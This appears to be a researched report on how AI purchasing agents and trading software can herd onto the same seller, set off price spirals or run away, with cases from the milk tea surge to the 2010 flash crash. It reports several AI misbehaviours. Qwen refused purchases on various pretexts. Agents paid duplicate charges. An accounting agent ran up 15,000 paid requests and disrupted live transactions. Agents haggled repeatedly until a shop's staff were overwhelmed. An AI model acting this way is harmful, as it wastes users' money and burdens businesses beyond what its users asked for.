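|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The scores measured without random numbers are close to the herding predictions and, with more than one Pro agent, far from the sharing predictions. However, each figure comes from only one to three runs, and the advantage of a single Pro agent is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The loss with six Pro agents doesn't prove that Gemini 3.1 Pro was taking the crowd into account. Six agents out of 11 that share any rule tend to form the majority, and even a rule that ignores the crowd has a predicted gap of −0.28.

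Private random numbers did not restore the advantage, and the single Pro agent lost its small advantage. One reason is that the agents seldom used the numbers. Only 58% of the Pro agents' choices matched a rule of choosing one side when the number was below 0.5 and the other when it was above, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Agents that did use the numbers would face a harder problem, because the right amount of randomness depends on how many others run the same model, which an agent shopping for one household has no way of knowing. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, strong agents must replace at least 22% of their decisions with coin flips to keep an advantage if they make up 30% of the population, and 67% if they make up half.

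A seller would care more about how unevenly the agents split than about which agents win, and the random numbers may have made the split more even. With six Pro agents, the variance of the gap between the two sides fell from 1.60 to 1.06 times what independent coin flips would produce. The lower figure comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the server experiments, in which different numbers spread out the requests of the models that used them.

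### Overcrowding in small groups

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language models play the El Farol game in groups of three or four. An agent gained a point if it went when the bar had room or stayed away when it did not, and lost a point otherwise. In games with four agents and two places, larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents flipping coins would overcrowd it in 31.25% of rounds.

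The comparison between large and small models is weak. The 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the agents' assigned personalities and the amount of added randomness all at once. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that any of these could have contributed to the gap, and they report no confidence intervals for it.

The 72.5% figure also contradicts another result in the paper, if both describe the same runs. The bar is overcrowded only when at least three of the four agents go, so if that happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have been in an overcrowded bar in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent experiments with large models belong to a category whose members averaged 21%.

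The agents' instructions made a bigger difference than model size. In games with three agents and a bar with room for one, agents described as optimistic overcrowded the bar in 89% of rounds, and agents told that patterns repeat did so in 81%. Cautious agents did so in 25%, about the same as if each agent had chosen at random with odds matched to the bar's capacity. A company that gives millions of purchasing agents the same default instructions could therefore influence how often too many of them choose the same seller, whatever model it uses.

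Mixing different models does not reliably prevent a rush either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running six small language models competed for a limited number of places. Having different models and learning from experience made overload more common when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but nearly eliminated it when there was more room.

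These models were tiny by current standards, and separate code turned their predictions into actions. When places were scarce, a calculated baseline of coin flips matched to the capacity did best. The result therefore supports well-calibrated randomness more than giving everyone the same model.

### Ten million orders for milk tea

The closest real event to a rush of AI shoppers began in China on 6 February 2026, when Alibaba launched a 3 billion yuan ($430 million) Lunar New Year promotion for its chatbot, Qwen. Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reported that anyone who updated the app or invited a new user received a 25-yuan voucher for a free milk tea. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, including branches of large chains such as Heytea and Luckin. According to GDN Online, users could order with just a chatbot prompt and pay without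 leaving the app.

Alibaba counted 10 million orders in the first nine hours, or about 300 a second. Chen reported in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (2026) that the app had outages that day and that the company said it was urgently adding computing resources. Delivery drivers queued outside a milk tea shop in Zhengzhou, and Michigan Public, citing online videos and reports, described chaos in some takeaway shops.

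On Sunday Qwen's official Weibo account said the chatbot was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. By Monday it had temporarily stopped issuing coupons, as Baptista reported in *Alibaba's overloaded AI chatbot stops issuing coupons, asks shoppers for patience* (2026). When Reuters tested Qwen with repeated requests to buy, it refused in various ways, blaming the number of participants (Malay Mail, 2026). Qwen said existing coupons would remain valid until 28 February, which gave people less reason to hurry. The campaign recovered quickly. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App's CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders* reports more than 120 million orders in the six days to 11 February.

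Free drinks had caused much the same trouble seven months earlier, without a chatbot. In July 2025, China's delivery companies competed with deep discounts in their ordinary apps, and the largest, Meituan, offered free milk tea. Sixth Tone's *Food Delivery Sales Frenzy Brings Bargains — and Market Turmoil* (2025) reported that Meituan's app briefly crashed and that four employees at one Shanghai shop made nearly 3,000 drinks in a day. Some shops withdrew their best-selling items or switched off delivery to reduce orders.

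That precedent suggests that the subsidy caused most of the Qwen surge. Customers also made the important decisions themselves, from claiming the voucher to approving the payment. They all acted within a few hours because Alibaba had announced a giveaway to everyone at once.

The chatbot probably made some difference. Every voucher order had to pass through Qwen, so its computing capacity became a bottleneck for 300,000 shops, although Meituan's crash shows that an ordinary app can be a bottleneck too. Qwen also made ordering easier. Alibaba designed it to apply available promotions automatically, and counted 1.56 million people aged 60 or over who made their first online purchase through the app. If each placed one order, though, they would account for only 1.3% of the six-day total.

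Qwen's suggestions may also have sent too many people to the same shops. Ten million orders in nine hours, spread evenly over 300,000 shops, come to about 33 per shop. Sixth Tone reported that daily orders at many Shanghai tea shops had doubled to between 300 and 500 during the 2025 promotions, which implies 150 to 250 on a normal day. Shops like these could have managed an extra 33, so the orders must have been spread very unevenly. Popular chains, busy hours and crowded city centres could explain that even if Qwen's suggestions had no effect. Alibaba could settle this by comparing how orders from Qwen and from its ordinary delivery app were distributed among shops, but it has not published the figures.

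The milk tea surge is therefore good evidence that simultaneous orders can overwhelm shops and apps, but poor evidence that similar AI models choose the same seller. A smaller case from November 2026 looks more like an overload caused by agents. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reports that a shop asked customers to stop using Qwen to haggle repeatedly because the requests were overloading its customer service. Most people would tire of asking for a discount after one or two refusals, but an agent can keep asking with almost no effort from its user.

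## Can automated buyers and sellers set off a price spiral or trade without end?

The shop that asked its customers to stop haggling through Qwen had people answering the messages, and people eventually object. If software had been answering, the haggling could have continued for as long as both programs ran. How much damage such a loop does depends largely on its loop gain, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance on each pass. At a gain of 0.5, a $1 price rise comes back as 50 cents, then 25 cents, and soon becomes negligible, but at a gain of 1.27 it comes back as $1.27, then $1.61, and exceeds $10 by the tenth pass.

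### The $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011 two Amazon sellers set off a price spiral using only simple pricing software. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic textbook. Amazon had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

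Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out both sellers' rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

At that gain the price doubles about every three rounds. Ten rounds from the price that Gawker gives lead to

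$2,198,177.95 × 1.268429¹⁰ ≈ $23,698,697.

The peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The $41 difference is well within the rounding of the two multipliers.

Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a price well above profnath's. But both rules ignored everything outside the pair, including the used copies at $35.54. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the gain would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 200 rounds.

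Each program reacted to the other's listed price, so the spiral could continue without any purchases. It did little harm because nobody would pay millions for a textbook, and anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If the spiral had also begun at around $135, it would have taken 41 rounds to reach the $2.2 million price that the laboratory found. At one round a day, it would have run for about six weeks without either seller stepping in.

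### When buyers' agents hop between sellers

Purchasing agents could add a second kind of loop, in which prices react to sales and sales react to prices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. A few companies sell much the same insurance or electricity, and many consumers have agents that look for the best deal. One company cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The company responds by raising its price, so the agents all switch to whichever company is now cheapest, and that company then raises its price too.

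A toy model with invented numbers shows when this hopping dies out and when it continues. Two sellers, A and B, offer identical goods, and every buyer chooses again in each round. Let d be the price gap, which is A's price minus B's in dollars. The cheaper seller leads in market share by k times the size of the gap, where k is the buyers' sensitivity to price. If k = 0.25 and d = 1, B leads by 25 percentage points, with 62.5% of buyers to A's 37.5%.

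The sellers then react. The busier one raises its price and the quieter one cuts its own, and together they change the gap by a dollars multiplied by the lead. With a = 10, a lead of 25 points changes the gap by $2.50. The next gap is therefore

d − a(kd) = (1 − ak)d.

The loop gain is 1 − ak. If it is negative, the gap changes sign every round, so the cheaper seller becomes the more expensive one. The gap shrinks as long as the gain is between −1 and 1, which requires ak to be below 2. The table starts from a $1 gap, with a = 10 and three levels of buyers' sensitivity.

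| Round | k = 0.05 (ak = 0.5) | k = 0.15 (ak = 1.5) | k = 0.25 (ak = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $2.25 |
| 3 | $0.13 | −$0.13 | −$3.38 |
| 4 | $0.06 | $0.06 | $5.06 |
| 5 | $0.03 | −$0.03 | −$4.94 |
| 6 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $5.06 |

In the last column, the gap grows by half in each round until it reaches $5.06. At any gap of $4 or more, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, so the sellers' reaction can't get any stronger. After reaching $5.06, the gap moves by $10 each round, to −$4.94 and back. It therefore cycles within bounds instead of exploding like the price of the fly book.

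For a given a, the buyers' sensitivity k determines whether small gaps grow. Once all the buyers are switching, the size of the swing depends only on a. If a were 3 and k were 1, for example, the gap would swing by $3. That is hardly noticeable on a $100 product, but all the orders would still move from one seller to the other in every round, which would be a bigger problem for the sellers' warehouses than for the buyers.

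Agents may well be sensitive enough to price to keep the hopping going. In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always picked the product that was 1% cheaper. If a $1 gap on a $100 product moves nearly every buyer, k is close to 1, and the hopping continues whenever a is above 2. But the mock store had no sellers that reacted to sales, so it can't be used to estimate a.

The cycle becomes a price spiral if sellers raise prices when demand surges but don't cut them when customers leave. Reid and colleagues describe companies that make such increases but don't mention companies that make the cuts. Suppose the busier seller adds the full $10 and the quieter one keeps its price unchanged. The gap goes through the same cycle, but the average of the two prices now rises by $5 every round, so a $100 product costs about twice as much after 20 rounds. This average rises by the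 same number of dollars each round, whereas the book's price rose by a growing amount.

Old information makes the loop less stable. If agents choose according to prices from one round ago, the gap settles only if ak is below 1 instead of 2. One safeguard that Reid and colleagues suggest is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A delay gives people time to step in, but it could make hopping more likely if the order then goes through without rechecking the price.

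The model leaves out much, including loyal customers, sellers that anticipate one another, and contracts. Most people don't change their insurance every day, so even an unstable loop in that market would develop slowly. Switching could be much faster for takeaway food and taxi rides, because people buy them often and sellers can change the price within minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

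A runaway chain of transactions can do great damage without a price spiral. Ordinary share-trading software, not AI, caused the best-known case. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

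Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. A counter tracked how many shares the router had bought or sold, so that it stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

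In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the missed server on 1 August, they started the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

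The server was working on 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but they did not usually read messages of that kind. Once the trouble began, they tried to fix it while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

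Knight's router kept buying because it had lost the signal to stop, which is normally a completed purchase. Unlike the loop behind the fly book, this one did not depend on the gain, and no rival's reaction amplified Knight's orders. Any system that buys repeatedly needs a stop signal, whether it trades shares or orders groceries.

A working limit would also have contained the loss. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Staff had to watch the screen of its main monitoring tool, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. A 2010 rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the regulator's first case under this rule, according to *SEC Charges Knight Capital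 With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013).

Knight could not have bought televisions this way, because a shop would soon have run out of stock or questioned 19,000 deliveries to one customer. Knight's case is more comparable to that of agents buying data or computing time, which a seller can supply in almost unlimited amounts.

### Agents that pay twice, or 15,000 times

Language-model agents can also pay again for something they have already bought. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks that involved buying financial data from simulated sellers with real digital money. Some sellers asked the agent to pay again for data it already had. The agents did so in 52 of 108 such encounters, although they could have checked their purchase history.

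Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Sonnet paid a seller another tenth of a cent for the same filing and finished at 1.3 cents. A spending limit would not have revealed the mistake, but a comparison with its receipts would have. One extra payment is not a loop, but an agent that pays every repeat charge relies on the seller to stop charging it. The amounts were tiny, and each model did each task only once.

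Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells an incident, reported by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, in which a business software agent caused real losses. A financial company had set the agent to correct discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent's tool failed to process a corrupted entry, the agent kept trying to repair the entry, and each attempt involved paid requests to other software. It made more than 15,000 of these requests in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions.

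The agent made more than four requests per second, in a failure that resembles Knight's on a much smaller scale. It had a task it could not finish and no limit on how much it could spend trying. Nobody attacked it, and no other agent prompted it to continue.

### Have AI agents been caught in loops with one another?

As of early December 2026, no large case has been documented of AI agents buying from or paying one another in a runaway loop. Much of the literature relies on scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), for example, presents scenarios about trading agents in an electricity grid. The rapid reselling among high-frequency traders during the 2010 flash crash in securities markets is a partial precedent.

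If such loops were common, x402 would be a likely place to find them. It is a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request. A program requests data, the server replies with a price, and the program resends the request with a signed payment. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Nobody has to approve each payment, and anyone can study the records.

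The records do contain many circular payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, one of the blockchains x402 uses. In 21.2% of them, the payer and the recipient were the same account, or the money circulated within a closed group of accounts. Another 63.8% took place within groups of accounts linked in other ways, mostly because they had received their first money from the same source. Only 15% of the payments demonstrably left such a group or came from an account outside any known one.

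In November 2025, three accounts paid themselves 27 million times, and all stopped within the same two seconds. In another group, one source sent 337 accounts $40 or $50 each, and those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. The recipient took in $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the source.

These loops were probably deliberate. Public lists rank services by number of completed payments, and the facilitator covers the blockchain's fees, so an operator can improve its ranking for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions, but accounts that stop within the same two seconds look more like scripts under one person's control than agents that happened to set one another off.

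Most payments ran from many accounts to one central recipient, a pattern nothing like a market in which agents trade with each other. Few pairs of accounts paid each other in both directions, and there were almost no chains in which A pays B and B pays C. A runaway exchange between two paying agents should produce such two-way payments and chains. The payment pattern would not reveal an agent that paid the same service thousands of times by mistake, because on the blockchain it would look like a regular customer.

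The records also do not show whether a payer is an AI agent or an ordinary script. Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs. The analysis started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. It then excluded self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up about half of the total. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents.

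That comes to between $154,000 and $1.9 million over more than a year. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the agent orders that Stripe recorded in four days around Black Friday. The estimate may be too low, because Hodge counted only payers whose amounts varied, which leaves out agents that always buy the same thing at the same price. Still, runaway loops have had little opportunity to develop in a market this small, so their absence is weak evidence that they won't occur.

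Laboratory markets have not produced such loops either, but the main one could hardly have done so. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, put agents on both sides of a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor on behalf of customers, and 300 represented the businesses. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

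Only customers' agents could start a search or pay, and each had one request to fulfil. Business agents could answer questions and make offers but could not buy supplies or switch suppliers. Agents could not ask for refunds. Under these rules, one completed sale could not set off a chain of others.

One model, Qwen3-14b, which is small by current standards, did sometimes make excessive purchases without any criteria for choosing, and sometimes criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out. This was a failure of single agents, and Bansal and colleagues did not find it in the stronger models. They also found that all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than that of better quality. Businesses that sell to such agents therefore have a strong incentive to let software answer at once, which could become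 a source of loops.

An experiment that could reveal loops would let agents on both sides buy, return goods and change prices over many rounds.

### What makes a loop stop

Falling demand stops many price spirals. Suppose the sellers in the hopping model raise their prices until half of the buyers' agents reach their users' price limits and drop out. If the sellers react to the number of extra orders, each surge is half as large, and so is their response. That reduces ak from 2.5 to 1.25, and the hopping dies out. Falling demand doesn't stop a spiral when programs react only to each other's listed prices, as the fly book's sellers did.

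Stock limits purchases of physical goods, and delivery times slow them down. In the invented example of the phone cases that went back and forth, the stock would never run out because the cases kept being returned, but each shipment would take days and give a person time to step in. Data and computing services have neither constraint, which is why the accounting agent could make 15,000 requests before anyone stopped it.

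Fees wear down loops in which the money comes back. If a fraction r of every payment returns to the payer, an initial sum B can finance total payments of

B + rB + r²B + … = B / (1 − r).

Here r, the share of each payment that comes back, acts as the loop gain, and because it is below 1, the payments eventually stop. With a 3% fee and everything else returned, r is 0.97, and $100 can fund about $3,300 of payments. If 98.3% comes back, as it did in the group with 337 accounts, the same $100 can fund about $6,000. With no fee or other losses, the money can circulate forever.

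A fixed fee is especially effective against tiny payments. The operator of that group lost only $6,917 on its 31.6 million payments, because the rest of the money came back. A charge of a tenth of a cent per payment would have added about $31,600 to that cost. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments on Base began their largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026. They could not separate the fee's effect from that of some of the biggest groups shutting down the same month.

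A budget stops loops that nothing else stops, if software outside the agent enforces it and every payment counts toward it. A $100 budget that subtracts refunds and other returned money from the total spent would have allowed the whole $6,000 in the example above. Even a strict budget protects only the user who sets it and does not prevent a correlated demand spike.

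## What caused the flash crash of 2010 and those that followed?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, although no news explained either movement. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. Their account centres on one trading order that had a strict limit on quantity but none on price or speed.

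The 2010 flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors who own many different shares often sell E-minis to protect against losses, because the seller gains when the index falls.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The SEC's chair told Congress that investors were already worried about Greece's finances, a British election and an upcoming jobs report. The staff found that the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time.

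At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole programme on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The company had sold on this scale once in the previous twelve months, when it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours.

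High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Much of their trading was with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

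By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain that the exchange had designed this pause to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. The pause began when such orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, but no contracts could be traded until an auction set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

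Individual shares were only then reaching their worst point. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between similar products, had passed the selling pressure on to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 3.9% at 2:42 and then lost another 573 points, or about 5.5%. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, so there were few buyers.

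During the 2010 crash, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from roughly $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and Apple traded at nearly $100,000 a share, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Market makers who had to post prices but did not want to trade had posted placeholder offers that nobody was supposed to accept. Once the serious orders were gone, automatic orders traded against these placeholders. Regulators later banned them.

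Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from ordinary investors. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. This was harsh on anyone whose trade fell just short of the cut-off. If a share had stood at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood.

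### Why a volume target was dangerous

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because traders can pass the same contract around many times. Tying sales to volume also made the programme sell faster when others traded more. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that about 99 E-minis traded per second on the three days before 6 May. At that rate, 9% of volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and selling 75,000 would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May the programme sold 35,000 in the thirteen and a half minutes before the pause, or about 2,600 a minute.

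Some of the volume that the algorithm was following came from its own sales. Suppose it sells S contracts in a minute, each of which changes hands m times, while everyone else's business adds a volume of B. Its sales in the next minute will be

0.09(B + mS).

The loop gain is 0.09m, where m is the number of times each contract trades. Sales settle at about 10% of B if each contract trades once, and at about 16% if each trades five times. Above eleven trades per contract, the gain exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute until the programme finishes or someone stops it. This is a simplified illustration. The loop's real strength that afternoon is unknown, because the staff report gives no value for m and much of the extra volume came from other worried investors.

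The Chicago Mercantile Exchange denied that the programme was to blame, pointing out that the programme's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. Those percentages are correct, but rapid reselling inflated the totals. Comparing the programme with the trading of investors who kept their positions is more informative. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, while the price was falling, investors building up large short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building up large long positions bought. The programme's sales over the same minutes, about 35,000 contracts, were as large as that difference.

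The price recovery after the pause suggests that the selling programme does not fully explain the crash. The programme still had 40,000 contracts to sell. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller stayed active until 2:51, so it must have sold them at about 7,000 a minute, nearly three times as fast as before the pause. The price rose anyway because buyers had come back.

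Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, also found that the size of a sale did not fully explain how far prices fell. They estimated how far prices should fall when someone sells a given quantity, and compared the estimates with five historical crashes. In two flash crashes, prices temporarily fell further than predicted, which they attribute to the speed of selling. In 1929, when investors sold more slowly, prices fell less than predicted.

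### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code identifying each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day but ended with a small position. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers.

The 16 accounts accounted for about a third of trading volume in the days before the crash, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could hold only a small fraction of what the programme was selling.

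The researchers then tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently as the price collapsed. For each second, they related changes in the traders' holdings to current and recent price changes. They found no significant difference from the previous three days, although the market makers' pattern did change.

However, the high-frequency traders' normal behaviour did little to calm the market. On ordinary days, they made 55% of the aggressive sales (those that accept a waiting buy order) in the last 100 contracts before the highest price offered by buyers dropped, compared with 34% of such sales overall. At the new, lower price, their share fell to 15%. They were good at selling to the last buyers at the old price, leaving slower traders with contracts that were about to lose value.

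These findings explain how a market could have record activity and almost no liquidity. They don't explain why the crash happened on that Thursday, since the same firms had behaved the same way from Monday to Wednesday without causing one. The records contain only completed trades, so they can't show how quickly anyone withdrew offers. The study also chose the 16 accounts for their similar habits and measured them as a group, so it is good evidence that the group wanted to hold very little, but weaker evidence about how closely each firm's decisions matched the others'.

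### Did one-sided orders drive market makers away earlier?

In 2011, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed that the crash had its origins hours before the sell programme. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, because they buy just before the price falls and sell just before it rises. Easley and colleagues call orders from these better-informed traders toxic. If most orders are to buy, or most are to sell, a market maker may suspect that the other traders know something and stop offering to trade.

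To measure this, they divided trading into n buckets of equal volume V and estimated how many contracts in each had come from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers. Their index is

VPIN = (sum of |buys − sells| over the n buckets) / nV.

A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 800 sales and 200 purchases contributes an imbalance of 600, or 0.6 of its volume, while an evenly split bucket contributes zero. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high imbalances in the hours before the crash.

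This would account for the thin order book that the programme met at 2:32, when more than half of the morning's buy orders were already gone, but not for the collapse at 2:45 in particular. The measurement is also disputed. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that the index reached its record high after the crash and that its predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. Market makers may well have left because they feared better-informed sellers, but the index is weak evidence for that explanation.

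### When prices in different markets came apart

Arbitrage normally keeps E-mini and SPY prices together and also gives E-mini sellers access to SPY's buyers. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that this arbitrage failed, leaving the large seller dependent on the few buyers in the E-mini market.

Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares drifted apart between trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares that showed this first were the first to collapse. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Using the large seller's own trading data, the researchers estimated that this disconnection cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the programme's value.

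Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available, so they used up waiting buy orders directly. Nanex, a market data firm, had argued that the algorithm never accepted existing buy orders and only posted offers for others to take.

The breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY helps explain why the E-mini recovered more slowly, since most of the programme's sales came after the breakdown. It is less convincing as an explanation of why prices began to fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were probably arbitrageurs took on most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers as the price fell, so arbitrage must have worked for at least part of that time. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were moving too fast for them to trade safely, which would make the breakdown a result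 of the crash as well as a cause. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders, intending to cancel them. Sarao's software placed large offers to sell E-minis slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade. Other traders' software could respond to these offers as if they were genuine. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 the offers totalled $170 million to $200 million for over two hours.

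Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had deceived the market, but not whether he had caused the crash, which neither offence required prosecutors to prove.

Sarao's false offers could have made an already one-sided order book look worse and encouraged buyers to leave, but the theory that they caused the crash has serious problems. According to the CFTC, he switched his software off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He also used similar methods for years without another crash of that size. His offers were worth at most a twentieth of the sell programme, which actually sold its contracts. At most, he probably contributed to the conditions in which the programme pushed prices down.

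### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The next major case, on 15 October 2014, began with buying of US Treasury bonds. These are loans to the American government, and their yield, the annual return to a buyer at the current price, falls when their price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the yield on the ten-year bond dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and returned to its starting point. Over the whole day, it ranged across 0.37 points but closed only 0.06 below where it opened, as the law firm Proskauer notes. Only three days since 1998 had seen larger ranges, all after major policy announcements.

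For the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), five agencies searched non-public trading records for a decisive order or piece of news and did not find "a clear, single cause". Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the developments they described instead: investors had changed their positions and their view of global risks, the order book had become thinner, and the flow of orders and the supply of liquidity had shifted.

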